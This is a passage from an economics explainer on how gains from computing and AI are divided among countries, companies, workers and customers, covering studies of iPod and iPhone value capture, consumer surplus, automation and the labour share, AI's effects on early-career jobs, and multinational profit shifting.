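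High margins on American technology make Americans richer than Europeans, but if the margins are steady, the gap stays roughly constant. If a phone costs $60 to make and sells for $100, the margin is 40%. If the cost falls 10% to $54 and the margin stays the same, the price also falls 10%, to $90, so customers still get the whole percentage fall. In Krugman's example, Europeans spend 4% of their income on technology, so a 40% margin transfers at most 1.6% of European income to the companies' owners, and some of that pays for research. The gap widens only if margins rise or people spend a growing share of their income on American technology, and both are possible with AI.

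Silicon Continent also argues that technology companies raise pay for everyone nearby, including hairdressers, whose services nobody can import. In Krugman's model this doesn't happen as long as America still makes some of the same traded goods as Europe, because competition in those goods ties all American wages to European ones. Silicon Continent's argument needs workers who cannot easily switch between industries, which is often true of real workers. The median employee at Meta earned $388,000 in 2025, which would be hard to explain if car workers could easily do the same jobs. So some of the gains stay with American workers and shareholders, though it is hard to measure how much.

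### Who keeps the price of an iPod or an iPhone?

Hardware studies show which producers can keep a margin. Linden, Kraemer and Dedrick (2007), in *Who Captures Value in a Global Innovation System?*, examined a video iPod that Apple sold for $299 from 2005. They took component prices from a "teardown" report, in which analysts take a product apart and estimate the price of each part. They multiplied each price by the supplier's gross margin, the share of sales revenue left after direct production costs. Toshiba's hard drive cost Apple $73 and Toshiba's margin was 26.5%, so they credited Japan with about $19 per iPod.

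| Where the $299 went | Amount |
|---|---|
| Apple's gross profit | $80 |
| Distributors and shops | $75 |
| Japanese suppliers' gross profit | $26 |
| Other American suppliers' gross profit | $8 |
| South Korean suppliers' gross profit | $1 |
| Production costs, factory wages and suppliers not yet analysed | $109 |

Workers in China assembled the iPod, but no major supplier was Chinese. *Who Profits from Innovation in Global Value Chains?* (Dedrick, 2012) estimates that China contributed less than 5% of the final value of the products in these studies, and about $5 of labour to each iPod. Yet each iPod added about $150 to the American trade deficit with China, because trade statistics count the whole factory price. About 41,000 jobs worldwide were connected with the iPod in 2006. A third were in the United States, including two-thirds of the engineering and professional jobs but only 30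 production jobs.

A company's profit margin depends on what it controls. In *Who profits from innovation in global value chains?*, Dedrick, Kraemer and Linden compared the iPod with notebook computers. Apple wrote the iPod's software, and its large orders gave it bargaining power over suppliers. Notebook makers had to buy their operating systems from Microsoft and often their processors from Intel, and both suppliers earned exceptional profits. Apple's gross profit on the iPod was 36% of the wholesale price, high but within the normal range for large electronics companies.

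The pattern continued with smartphones. *Capturing Value in Global Networks*, a study of the iPhone and iPad, found that Apple kept the largest share of the value and that most of the benefits went to the United States, even though factories in China made most of the components. Apple kept about 42% of the $809 price of an iPhone 7, according to IP-Watch (2017). Samsung kept 34% of the price of its Galaxy S7, according to WIPO (2017), the United Nations agency for intellectual property. Subtracting the other costs WIPO lists for Huawei's P9 leaves the Chinese company about 42%, the same as Apple. A company therefore doesn't have to be American to keep a large share, but it needs its own brand and design. Dedrick and Kraemer found in *Intangible assets and value capture in global value chains* that Apple still earned most of the industry's profits because it sold so many expensive phones.

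These studies are compatible with Bayoumi and Haacker's results. Factories that compete to assemble a product earn thin margins and pass most of their savings on. The company that owns the design keeps more, and its home country gains through salaries and shareholders' income even if the company records the profit elsewhere. The studies only show how sellers divide the price, so they leave out what buyers gain. Someone willing to pay $400 for an iPod that sold for $299 gained $101, wherever they lived.

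### Chip exporters in the AI boom

Between 1996 and 2000, chip prices fell relative to other prices by about 12% a year in South Korea and 15% in Taiwan. The AI boom has raised some prices, including those of memory chips. Samsung and SK Hynix are among the largest makers of memory chips, so South Korea should gain from its terms of trade, after losing from them in the 1990s.

Suppose a country's memory exports are worth 5% of its GDP, and their price rises 40% while the number of chips stays the same. The country earns an extra 2% of GDP at its foreign customers' expense and can buy more from abroad, but its GDP at constant prices does not change. Growth figures therefore understate a memory exporter's gain in a shortage, just as they overstated it when prices were falling.

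Taiwan's position is less clear. Its AI-related exports to the United States were worth about 14% of its GDP in the second quarter of 2025, according to TrendFlows' *How the AI Build-Out Rewired Global Goods Trade in 2025*, which cites a Federal Reserve note. That figure counts the full price of each server, including imported parts. If foreign parts made up 60% of the price, the exports would contribute about 5.6% of Taiwan's GDP. Expensive memory also raises costs for Taiwanese server makers, who gain from the shortage only if their prices rise by more than their costs.

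The shortage shows that making hardware can pay well when demand exceeds what factories can produce. But it does not overturn the lesson of the 1990s, because gains from scarcity need no improvement in technology and shrink as companies build new factories. Users of AI also kept gaining while chip demand surged, because AI output of a given quality kept getting much cheaper.

### AI gains passing through trade

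Companies that use AI to produce other things also pass some of the gain abroad. If a British bank uses AI to cut its costs and competes for foreign clients, those clients pay less. According to Filippucci and colleagues, the industries most exposed to AI, such as finance and IT services, produce about three quarters of Luxembourg's exports and about 40% of those of Ireland, Israel and the United Kingdom. In their model, prices fall most in the industries where AI raises productivity most. In mining and other industries where foreign products are close substitutes, prices fall by more than productivity rises.

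To see how much a country could gain from other countries' use of AI, the team simulated each country using none while the rest of the world adopted it. The country benefited from cheaper imports, but its exporters faced cheaper competitors and earned less. The net gain was modest, and the loss of competitiveness was largest for countries that sell knowledge-intensive services. If every country used AI as widely as the United States, even those with the smallest gains would add about 0.7 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, compared with about 0.1 at their projected adoption rates.

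*AI and Trade*, by Muhammed Yıldırım, a co-author of the original study, applies the same model to Europe. It splits each country's gain over ten years into the effects of its own AI use, cheaper products from other countries, and changes in competitiveness. Ireland gains more than the United States because it is very open to trade and sells many knowledge-intensive services. It gains almost as much from AI use abroad as from its own. France produces more of what it needs and gains little from abroad. The gains in Romania, Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus stay below the world average, so trade does not make up for low adoption.

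Yıldırım also varied how fast the European Union (EU) adopts AI. If it keeps pace with its trading partners, its share of world income hardly changes. If it adopts AI more slowly than they do, which could happen partly because of its stricter AI rules, its share falls by 2.5% to 4.1%. Part of that drop could come from other countries growing faster, so it doesn't mean Europeans become poorer by the same amount.

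The simulations show what countries gain from using AI but not what they gain from making it, because Filippucci and colleagues leave AI companies out of the model and assume that competition keeps their prices low. If AI companies can keep charging far more than their costs, as the 70% margin suggests, the simulations overstate what other countries gain and understate what the United States gains. Open-weight models, which companies can download and run on their own computers, limit how much AI companies can charge by giving customers a cheaper alternative.

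## Who gained within countries: customers, workers or shareholders?

When a new technology makes a country richer, its residents can gain as customers who pay lower prices, as workers who earn more, or as shareholders who collect larger profits. Most people are both customers and workers, so a fall in prices that leaves wages unchanged makes workers better off too. But someone who loses a job to a machine may lose far more in wages than they save from lower prices.

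### How much innovators keep

Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, estimated how much of the gain from new technology stays with the companies that create it. If innovators kept most of the cost savings, prices would fall much less than costs, and profits would rise whenever total factor productivity (TFP) grew quickly. Nordhaus found very little of this pattern in American business outside farming. In an earlier version covering 1948 to 2001, Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep about 7% of the gain at first and judged that competition then erodes their share by about 20% a year.

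Suppose an invention saves the economy $100 every year. The inventor keeps $7 in the first year and a fifth less each year after that, for a total of about $35 over twenty years. Everyone else receives about $1,965, so the inventor's share is 1.7%. Nordhaus gives less weight to benefits far in the future, which raises the share to 2.2%.

The 2.2% is an average over all innovation, including failed projects and ideas that anyone could copy. TFP also grows because of public research and better management, which nobody could have sold. Profits that don't move with productivity growth hardly affect the estimate, so it may miss much of what a company earns by dominating the same market for decades. The estimate is therefore rough, but innovators' share would have to be many times larger for them to receive more of the gain than their customers.

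### Paying people to give up free services

Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers would have paid for something and what they did pay. GDP counts only the payment, so it misses most of the value of a free service. *How much is social media worth?* (2018), by Jay Corrigan and co-authors, cites an estimate that buyers on the auction site eBay gained $7 billion in 2003, with a median gain of $4 per purchase. eBay reported a profit of about $0.4 billion that year, or roughly $1 for every $16 its buyers gained.

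Because a free service has no price, researchers estimate its surplus by offering to pay people to stop using it. Corrigan and co-authors held auctions in which people named the payment they would need to deactivate their Facebook accounts, and the winners had to follow through. The average user wanted more than $1,000 to deactivate for a year.

Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Gannamaneni, in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, gave each person a simple choice between keeping a service and receiving a stated sum of money. Varying the sum shows how many people would give up the service at each price. The median Facebook user wanted about $48 for a month in 2016. For whole categories of services in 2017, the median user wanted these amounts for a year:

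| Service | Payment needed to give it up for a year |
|---|---|
| Search engines | $17,530 |
| Email | $8,414 |
| Online maps | $3,648 |
| Social media | $322 |

Few people could afford to pay $17,530 a year for search. The amount someone would accept to give up a service is not limited by their income, and it is usually larger than the amount they would pay to get it. Most choices between whole categories were also hypothetical. The estimates are good evidence that free services are worth much more than the advertising that pays for them, but adding these estimates to GDP unadjusted would be a mistake.

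Another problem is that people may need a large payment to leave social media only because their friends are staying. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and co-authors found that American students wanted $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks if others stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone to leave, themselves included. Part of the $59 was therefore compensation for being left out, rather than surplus from using TikTok.

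### Broadband and pay in Norway

Computers and the internet also changed what employers were willing to pay for different kinds of work. Norway's broadband rollout is an unusually good test because it reached different municipalities in different years. In the early 2000s the government wanted affordable broadband everywhere but had limited funds, so it expanded coverage in stages. Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad (2015), in *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet*, compared how wages, employment and output changed as broadband spread between 2001 and 2007. Wages and industry had not already been following a different path in the municipalities that got broadband early, although towns tended to get it sooner until 2002. Leaving out the big cities did not change the results.

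The table shows the estimated effect of going from no broadband to full availability.

| Workers | Hourly wage | Share with a job |
|---|---|---|
| With a college degree | +2.0% | +2.3 points |
| Finished high school | −0.8% | +0.4 points |
| Did not finish high school | −1.1% | −0.4 points |

Broadband seems to have helped people who solve problems and handle information, and to have replaced some routine work. Its effect on inequality was fairly small. Akerman and colleagues estimate that by 2007 broadband had raised graduates' wages by 1.8% and lowered everyone else's by 0.6%. Only the gains for graduates and the wage loss for people who did not finish high school are too large to be plausibly due to chance.

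Companies gained more than their staff did. A rise of 10 percentage points in broadband availability raised output by about 0.4% with the same equipment and workers. If that holds all the way to full availability, the total gain is about 4%, close to the one-time gain of around 3% that Czernich and colleagues found across countries. But only about a fifth of the increase in graduates' productivity went into their pay. The study covers only the first few years, and that share may have changed later as companies competed for graduates.

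### Automation and American wages

Over a longer period, the effects on pay differences have been much larger. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) attribute 50% to 70% of the changes in the American wage structure over four decades to falling relative pay for groups of workers who did routine work in industries that automated quickly.

They divided workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, race and whether they were born in the United States. For each group they estimated how much of its work machines had taken over since 1980, in three steps:

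- They estimated how far automation had reduced the share of each industry's income that goes to workers.
- They multiplied this by the share of the group's pay that came from the industry.
- They multiplied the result by how much more routine the group's work was than the average in that industry.

If a group of workers earned 30% of its pay in car making, where automation had cut the labour share by 20%, and did 1.5 times as much routine work as its colleagues, then automation in car making took over about 9% of all the group's work (0.30 × 0.20 × 1.5). Groups that lost more work this way had much weaker wage growth.

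The 50–70% covers differences in pay between groups, not inequality within a group, such as the gap between two male graduates of the same age. It does not mean that automation lowered average pay. Acemoglu and Restrepo also had no staggered roll-out like Norway's to rule out other causes. Men without degrees who worked in manufacturing also faced competition from China and lost union protection. The link remained when Acemoglu and Restrepo allowed for such influences, so automation is a strong candidate for the main cause. The role of computers is less clear, because the estimate also includes robots and other specialised machinery.

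In their model, pay can also change a lot when productivity rises only a little. If a machine does a job only slightly more cheaply than a person, the worker loses the whole wage while the economy gains only the saving.

### Why workers' share of income fell

The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the labour share in American business outside farming at about 63% in 2000, 57% in 2016 and 54% in late 2025. The level depends on how statisticians divide the income of the self-employed between work and capital. In 2013 Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin attributed about a third of the decline up to then to that choice. Companies that move profits between countries also distort the measured share. Even so, few economists now doubt that it has fallen.

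Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman found in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014) that the share of corporate income going to workers had fallen by about 5 percentage points worldwide since 1975. They also found that investment goods had become about 25% cheaper relative to consumer goods, largely because of computers. Workers' share fell most in countries where equipment prices fell most. Karabarbounis and Neiman attribute about half of the worldwide decline to cheaper equipment.

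This works only if companies replace workers with machines fairly easily. Suppose workers receive $64 of every $100, equipment gets 25% cheaper and wages stay the same. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers.

| Elasticity | Equipment per worker | Spending on equipment per worker | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +15% | −13% | rises from 64% to 67% |
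| 1.25 (Karabarbounis and Neiman) | +43% | +7% | falls from 64% to 62% |

If the elasticity is between 0.3 and 0.7, as most other studies find, cheaper equipment should have raised the labour share. Countries where equipment prices fell fastest may also have differed in other ways that reduced the labour share, which is hard to rule out by comparing countries.

David Autor and four co-authors offer a different explanation in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020). Some companies, which they call superstar firms, are so productive that they need few workers for each dollar of sales, and these companies have gained market share. Suppose ordinary firms pay 70% of their income to workers and superstar firms pay 40%. If the superstars' share of the industry's income grows from 20% to 40%, the industry's labour share falls from 64% to 58%, although no firm has changed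 the share it pays to workers.

American census records from 1982 to 2012 fit this account well. The labour share of the average firm hardly fell. Most of the overall decline came from sales moving to firms with low labour shares, and it was largest in industries where a few companies had increased their share of sales the most. Cheaper computers alone would not produce this pattern, because small firms could buy them too, but computers probably helped the superstars grow. A retailer with 2,000 shops can spread the cost of a stock-control system over far more sales than a family shop can, and Autor and co-authors found that sales became more concentrated in industries with faster technological progress.

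Economists disagree about whether the superstar firms won by being better or by escaping competition. Customers share the gain through lower prices if the firms were better, but pay for part of the profit if the firms escaped competition. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimate that the average American markup, the amount by which price exceeds the cost of one more unit, rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in 2016. Much of the extra margin pays for overheads such as software and research, so the rise in markups overstates the rise in profit.

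The shift towards profits matters for inequality because the richest tenth of American households hold close to 90% of the shares that households own, according to the Federal Reserve. INET reports that median weekly earnings have risen 10.5% since 2000 after inflation, while GDP per person has grown by roughly 40%. Part of that gap arises because the consumer prices used to adjust earnings have risen faster than the prices of everything the country produces. The lower labour share and faster pay growth for high earners explain some of the rest.

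### A small share and enormous profits

Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep 2.2% of the value of their innovations seems hard to reconcile with the profits of the largest technology companies. In a $30 trillion economy where TFP grows 1% a year, each year's innovations add $300 billion to annual output. If innovators keep 7% of that at first, they earn $21 billion from the newest innovations. If those profits then shrink by 20% a year, all American innovators earn $105 billion a year (21/0.2) from new and old innovations combined. Apple alone reported a profit of $112 billion for its 2025 financial year.

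Both figures can be true for several reasons. More than half of Apple's sales are outside the Americas, so its profit comes from a much larger economy than the American one. Its profit also includes the ordinary return on its investments, which Nordhaus leaves out. The losses of companies that fail lower the average but not Apple's results. And some of Apple's profit probably comes from its strong brand and control of an app store more than from any recent invention.

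A large profit can also be a small part of the value a company creates, as the eBay figures show. But Nordhaus's data end in 2001, before smartphones and most of the growth in free services paid for by advertising. Innovators may well keep more than 2.2% today, particularly where customers can't easily move to a rival. The older estimate still illustrates the broader point that competitors usually copy an invention and pass on the savings.

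### AI, experience and pay

Computers and broadband mostly helped educated workers, but early experiments suggested that generative AI might narrow differences between workers. In *Generative AI at Work*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support staff at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies based on the conversations of the most successful staff. Workers with the assistant resolved 14% more issues per hour on average, the figure Acemoglu used in his forecast. New and less skilled workers resolved 34% more, while experienced workers gained almost nothing. The assistant seems to have passed some of the best workers' know-how to their colleagues.

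A worker who produces more does not necessarily earn more. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, looked for effects of AI chatbots on pay in Denmark, where researchers can link surveys to official records of every worker's earnings and hours. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations where AI is particularly useful, including programmers, journalists, accountants and teachers. They compared workers who used chatbots with similar workers who did not, before and after ChatGPT's release.

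By December 2024, chatbot users' earnings and hours had not changed measurably compared with those of non-users. The estimates are precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than 2%. Daily users and people who reported large time savings did no better, and there was no clear effect in any of the 11 occupations studied.

An effect smaller than 2% is roughly what we should expect. Bick and colleagues found that AI saved 2.3% of working time averaged over all American workers. Since 43% of them used it, the saving was about 5% per user. If a fifth of that went to workers' pay, as in Norway, users' earnings would rise by only about 1%. The Danish result is therefore good evidence against large early effects on pay, but it can't show that workers will receive nothing from AI.

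Work changed more than pay did. Most chatbot users (85%) spent the time they saved on other tasks. Where employers encouraged AI use, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI's output, compared with 8% elsewhere. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings. AI may not have caused all of this, because people who move to better jobs may be more ambitious or more willing to try new tools. Too few users changed occupation to raise average earnings.

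### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most worrying evidence is about people starting their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for American employers. It follows the same firms, which together employ 3.5 to 5 million people, from January 2021 to June 2026, and ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could speed up.

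Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while in other occupations it grew about 10%. Employment in the exposed jobs is 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81), compared with 15% lower in July 2025. Companies are mostly hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more, and base pay has hardly adjusted. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these companies rose about 6%.

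Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Some differences between the two sets of occupations began before ChatGPT, and the gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires. It is also smaller in national surveys, perhaps because large firms are overrepresented in the ADP data. But other evidence suggests that AI is involved. The decline is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where AI mainly helps people do the tasks themselves. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology companies.

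Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline in early-career employment in exposed occupations in Denmark, but it was no larger at workplaces that encouraged AI use than at others. If AI were replacing young workers, those workplaces would probably have cut back more. Companies might instead have reduced hiring because they expected AI to improve, whether or not they already used it. The Danish records also end in December 2024, before AI systems could carry out long programming tasks with little help, so they can't be used to test whether AI explains why the American gap has grown since then.

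AI can make novices more productive and still reduce demand for them. The customer-support company gave a better tool to new staff it already employed. A company deciding whether to hire can give the same tool to its experienced staff and leave the junior position empty. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI mainly replaces the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, while experienced workers also have practical knowledge that nobody has written down. If so, recent graduates in office jobs, who were among those who gained from computers and broadband, are most at risk from AI. Companies would also be saving money by cutting the jobs in which people used to gain experience, and the harm from that would appear only years later.

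### What AI is worth to its users

AI's customers seem to have gained a lot already. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) used the same method as the studies of free online services. They asked a representative sample of American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in return for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. Users required an average of $98 in July 2025 and $124.50 in March 2026. Multiplying the March figure by 115 million users and twelve months gives a surplus of $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion.

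The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* updates the estimate to $183 billion in July 2026. The number of users kept growing after March, but the value per user fell slightly.

Consumers worldwide paid an estimated $14.2 billion for these tools in 2025, far less than the consumer surplus in the United States alone. For 2024, Collis compared a surplus of $97 billion with American revenue of about $7 billion, so users received about 93% of the combined total. The sellers' 7% happens to match Nordhaus's estimate of what innovators keep at first. But the 7% is revenue before costs, and it excludes most of what businesses pay for AI.

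The total depends heavily on the minority of users who value AI most. In March 2026, the median user wanted only $11.48 a month to give it up. If every user valued AI at that amount, the surplus would be about $16 billion a year, roughly the same as worldwide consumer revenue. However, 12% of people refused even $500, and the calculation doesn't count any value above that amount. The question was also hypothetical, and people often name larger sums when no money will change hands.

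About half of the users in the survey also used AI for work, so some of the compensation they would want for giving it up reflects the help it gives them with their jobs. That help already appears in GDP if it raises their output, and adding the whole surplus to measured growth would then count it twice.

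## How does profit shifting change which country records the gains?

Technology companies pass on most of the value of their inventions but still keep large profits, and multinationals have some choice about where they report those profits. Profit shifting means reporting profit, for tax reasons, in a country that taxes it less than the country where the company earned it. Much of it is legal. It can lower one country's GDP and raise another's without any jobs or factories moving, so GDP can be a misleading measure of which countries gained from a new technology.

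### Three ways to move a profit

Tax authorities treat each company in a multinational group as a separate business. Suppose a software group has a subsidiary in Germany, which taxes profit at 30%, and another in Ireland, which taxes it at 12.5%. Every €40 million of profit that the group reports in Ireland instead of Germany saves it €7 million in tax.

The group can move the €40 million through its transfer prices, the prices that one part of a company charges another. If the Irish subsidiary raises its bill to the German one for technical support by €40 million, that much profit moves from Germany to Ireland. Loans within the group have a similar effect. If the Irish subsidiary lends the German one €800 million at 5%, the German subsidiary can deduct €40 million of interest a year from its taxable profit. The group can also transfer the rights to its software to the Irish subsidiary, which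 then charges the German one €40 million a year to use them.

Each method saves the same tax, but the loan leaves GDP unchanged. A company pays interest out of value it has already added, whereas support bills and licence fees count as purchases from another business and reduce the value it adds. So the higher bill or the licence fee moves €40 million from German GDP to Irish GDP. In *The Missing Profits of Nations*, Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman (2022) estimate that interest made up only about 15% of the profit that multinationals shifted in 2015, so most shifting changes GDP as well as tax bills.

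Software and patents are especially suited to the licence method. Tax authorities require companies in the same group to charge each other what unrelated companies would pay, a rule called the arm's-length principle. They can look up the market price of a tonne of steel, but nobody else sells the same patent or algorithm, so there is no price to compare. A group can transfer the rights to another of its companies at a low price while the product has few customers, and the later profits then go to the new owner. The transfer also needs only a contract, so it avoids the years it takes to move a chip factory.

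Bilicka, Devereux and Güçeri, in *Balancing profit shifting and investment*, estimate from British tax returns that setting up a profit-shifting arrangement costs a company about 1.5% of its true taxable profit and running it costs another 3%. This favours large companies with products that sell worldwide, because they can spread the legal and accounting costs over more profit.

### An iPhone in the national accounts

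In *Offshore Profit Shifting and Aggregate Measurement*, Guvenen, Mataloni and colleagues (2017) explain the effect on GDP with a hypothetical iPhone that sells for $750 outside the United States. Apple pays suppliers and assemblers in Asia $250. Customers pay the remaining $500 for the design, software and brand, all of which Apple's staff in California created in the example.

If Apple's American parent company owns the design, the $500 counts as an American export, recorded as a charge for the use of intellectual property. If Apple has transferred the design to an Irish subsidiary, the $500 counts toward Irish GDP. The United States then records the profit only as income from an investment abroad, which is part of GNI but not GDP. The table also includes Irish tax of 12.5%.

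| Legal owner of the design | US GDP | US GNI | Irish GDP | Irish GNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American parent | +$500 | +$500 | 0 | 0 |
| Irish subsidiary | 0 | +$437.50 | +$500 | +$62.50 |

The change in paperwork lowers US GDP by the whole $500 but lowers US GNI only by the Irish tax, because American shareholders still own the profit. This is the reverse of the foreign-owned data centre described earlier, which raises the host country's GDP far more than its residents' income. Real products are less clear-cut, since engineers in several countries may have worked on the design, and each country should then get a share of the $500.

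### Putting the profit back into American GDP

To estimate how much profit American companies had moved, Guvenen and colleagues used confidential surveys that US multinationals must complete for the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The surveys cover 1982 to 2016 and list each company's profits, wages, buildings and equipment, and research spending, at home and abroad. Guvenen and colleagues added up each company's worldwide profit and divided it among countries according to where its staff and capital were.

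Suppose a company earns $100 in profit worldwide but reports only $30 of it in the United States. Its American operations account for 80% of its wages, 70% of its buildings and equipment, and 90% of its intangible capital. These shares average 80%, so the method assigns $80 of the profit to the United States, which adds $50 to American GDP.

On average, the method moves back into US GDP 38% of the income that American companies recorded on their foreign direct investment, meaning stakes of at least a tenth in companies abroad. The amount moved was small until the late 1990s, peaked at $189 billion in 2010 (about 1.7% of American business output), and fell to $140 billion by 2016. An earlier version of the study put the 2010 share at 2.5% or more, according to Equitable Growth's *How corporate profit-shifting distorts the measurement of U.S. productivity*.

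Changes in American tax rules explain much of the rise and fall in profit shifting. In 1995 new rules made it easier for a foreign subsidiary to pay part of the cost of research in return for rights to some of the income. From 1997 American companies could treat several foreign subsidiaries as one for tax purposes, so payments between them no longer triggered American tax. The tax authorities tightened the 1995 rules between 2008 and 2011, as shifting began to decline. High oil prices also contributed to the 2010 peak, because they gave oil companies more profit to shift.

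The method assumes that a dollar of wages or capital earns the same profit wherever a company spends it, which cannot be exactly right. The estimate also depends on the measure used to divide profit among countries. Using only buildings and equipment adds $1.5 trillion to American GDP over 2000–2016, while using only intangible capital adds $2.7 trillion. Guvenen and colleagues measure intangible capital by research spending, which leaves out brands, and brands matter a great deal to a company like Apple. But the results support the method. It uses no information about tax rates, yet most of the profit it moves comes out of low-tax places such as the Netherlands, Bermuda and Ireland. After the shifted profit is removed, tax rates no longer help predict how much a company earned in each country.

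Adding the missing output raises labour productivity, because the hours worked stay the same.

| Labour productivity growth, % a year | Official | Corrected for profit shifting |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–2004 | 3.08 | 3.13 |
| 2004–2010 | 2.06 | 2.19 |
| 2010–2016 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 2004–2016 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Correcting for profit shifting adds 0.13 percentage points a year to measured growth in 2004–2010, when shifting grew faster than the economy, and subtracts 0.12 points a year after 2010, when shifting shrank. It makes no difference over 2004–2016 as a whole. The correction also makes the boom before 2004 slightly stronger, so the slowdown that followed looks a little worse.

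The missing output is concentrated in companies that do a lot of research. At its peak in 2008, the correction raises value added by 6.6% in research-intensive industries, and it never raises it by more than 1% in other industries. Two broad groups of manufacturers, one including computers and electronics and the other pharmaceuticals and oil, account for almost two-thirds of the missing output in 2016. Even in research-intensive industries, where output per hour nearly tripled between 1994 and 2016, the correction adds only about 2 percentage points to that total growth.

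Correcting for profit shifting lowers workers' measured share of income, because all the output it adds is profit. With the correction, the American labour share fell by 0.9 percentage points more between 1987 and 2008 than in the official figures. From 2001 to 2016 it fell by about 7.5 points with or without the correction, so profit shifting does not explain that decline.

Official figures are less accurate for Europe. Tørsløv and colleagues find that capital's share of corporate output rose by about 4 percentage points in the European Union's high-tax countries between 1985 and 2015, although official statistics show little change in most of them. This favours explanations of the falling labour share that apply to many countries, such as cheaper equipment, over those specific to the United States.

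### How much profit moves worldwide

The American surveys cover only American companies. To estimate profit shifting by all multinationals, Tørsløv and colleagues compared the profits of foreign-owned and local companies in tax havens, which they define as places where companies pay little tax and foreign-owned ones report unusually high profits. Their list includes Ireland, Switzerland and Singapore as well as small islands. In 2015, foreign-owned companies in Ireland reported about $8 of profit for every dollar they paid in wages, while local companies reported about 50 cents. In countries with higher taxes, foreign-owned companies were slightly less profitable than local ones.

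The method assumes that, without shifting, foreign-owned companies in a haven would earn as much profit per dollar of wages as local ones. Suppose the foreign-owned companies pay $10 billion in wages and report $80 billion in profit, while local companies earn 50 cents per dollar of wages. Then $5 billion of the profit would be counted as earned in the haven and $75 billion as shifted from other countries. To trace where the shifted profit came from, Tørsløv and colleagues used the unusually large licence fees, management fees and interest that companies in other countries paid to each haven. These payments came to about $650 billion in 2015, close to the $616 billion they had calculated from profits. Because the two figures come from different data, their closeness gives the estimate some support.

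Gidron, Wier and Zucman (2026), in *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*, calculate that companies shifted 4% of their foreign profits to tax havens in 1975 and 34%, or $1,038 billion, in 2023. Foreign profits are those a company reports outside the country of its headquarters. They also grew much faster than other profits after the early 1990s. Governments lost less than 1% of their corporate tax revenue to shifting in 1975 and 7.6%, or $267 billion, in 2023.

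Most of the increase came in two periods. The share climbed from 11% in 1980 to 22% in 1998, stayed near 20% through the 2000s, and jumped from 22% in 2010 to 36% in 2015. Gidron and colleagues think the profits of giant American technology companies may explain the jump, but they have not tested this. Their figures before 2015 are rough because global data do not go back that far. For those years, they assume that American companies always accounted for about half of all shifted profit, so the upward trend is more reliable than the figure for any one year.

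Guvenen and colleagues found that profit shifting out of the United States was already declining after 2010, but American companies also shift profits that they earn in Europe. In 2015, American groups owned about half of the world's shifted profit, although only 23% of the world total had left the United States. High-tax countries in the European Union lost profit worth about 1.5% of their GDP, compared with 0.8% for the United States. American shareholders therefore gained from shifting partly at the expense of European governments.

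In 2023, companies shifted $184 billion of profit to Ireland, more than to any other haven, followed by the Netherlands and Singapore. Gidron and colleagues estimate that Germany lost revenue equal to 34% of the corporate tax it collected, France 25%, Britain 23%, the United States 7% and Japan 2%.

### Did the reforms reduce it?

Two reforms during this period aimed to stop profit shifting. In 2015 the OECD launched its Base Erosion and Profit Shifting project, a package of 15 measures that mainly helped tax authorities enforce the arm's-length principle. In December 2017 the United States passed the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act, which cut the federal corporate tax rate from 35% to 21%, introduced a minimum tax on some foreign income, and limited the deductions companies could take for payments to low-tax affiliates.

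The share of foreign profits that companies shifted grew by 0.7 percentage points a year before 2015, then fell by 0.3 points a year. If the earlier trend had continued, the share would have been more than 40% in 2023, instead of 34%. Gidron and colleagues conclude that the reforms had some effect, though they do not claim to have proved it. Separate figures for American companies help distinguish the effects of the two reforms.

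| Share of foreign profits shifted to havens | 2015 | 2018 | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American multinationals | 46% | 51% | 51% | 43% | 41% |
| Other multinationals | 31% | 27% | 29% | 27% | 31% |
| All | 36% | 34% | 36% | 31% | 34% |

American companies account for the whole decline after 2018. The OECD project was supposed to restrain companies from many countries, but companies from outside the United States shifted as large a share in 2023 as in 2015. This suggests that the American law mattered more than the OECD project.

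The timing doesn't fit that explanation well. The American share dipped to 48% in 2019 but was back at 51% in 2020, and the lasting fall came only in 2021, three years after the new law took effect. *Did the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act Reduce Profit Shifting by US Multinational Companies?* (Garcia-Bernardo, Janský and Zucman, 2022) used data up to 2019 or 2020 and cited an earlier study that found no sign of profits returning to the United States. Companies may have needed a few years to respond to the law. The global minimum tax, which many countries began to apply in 2024, came too late to affect these figures directly, although some companies may have changed their plans in advance.

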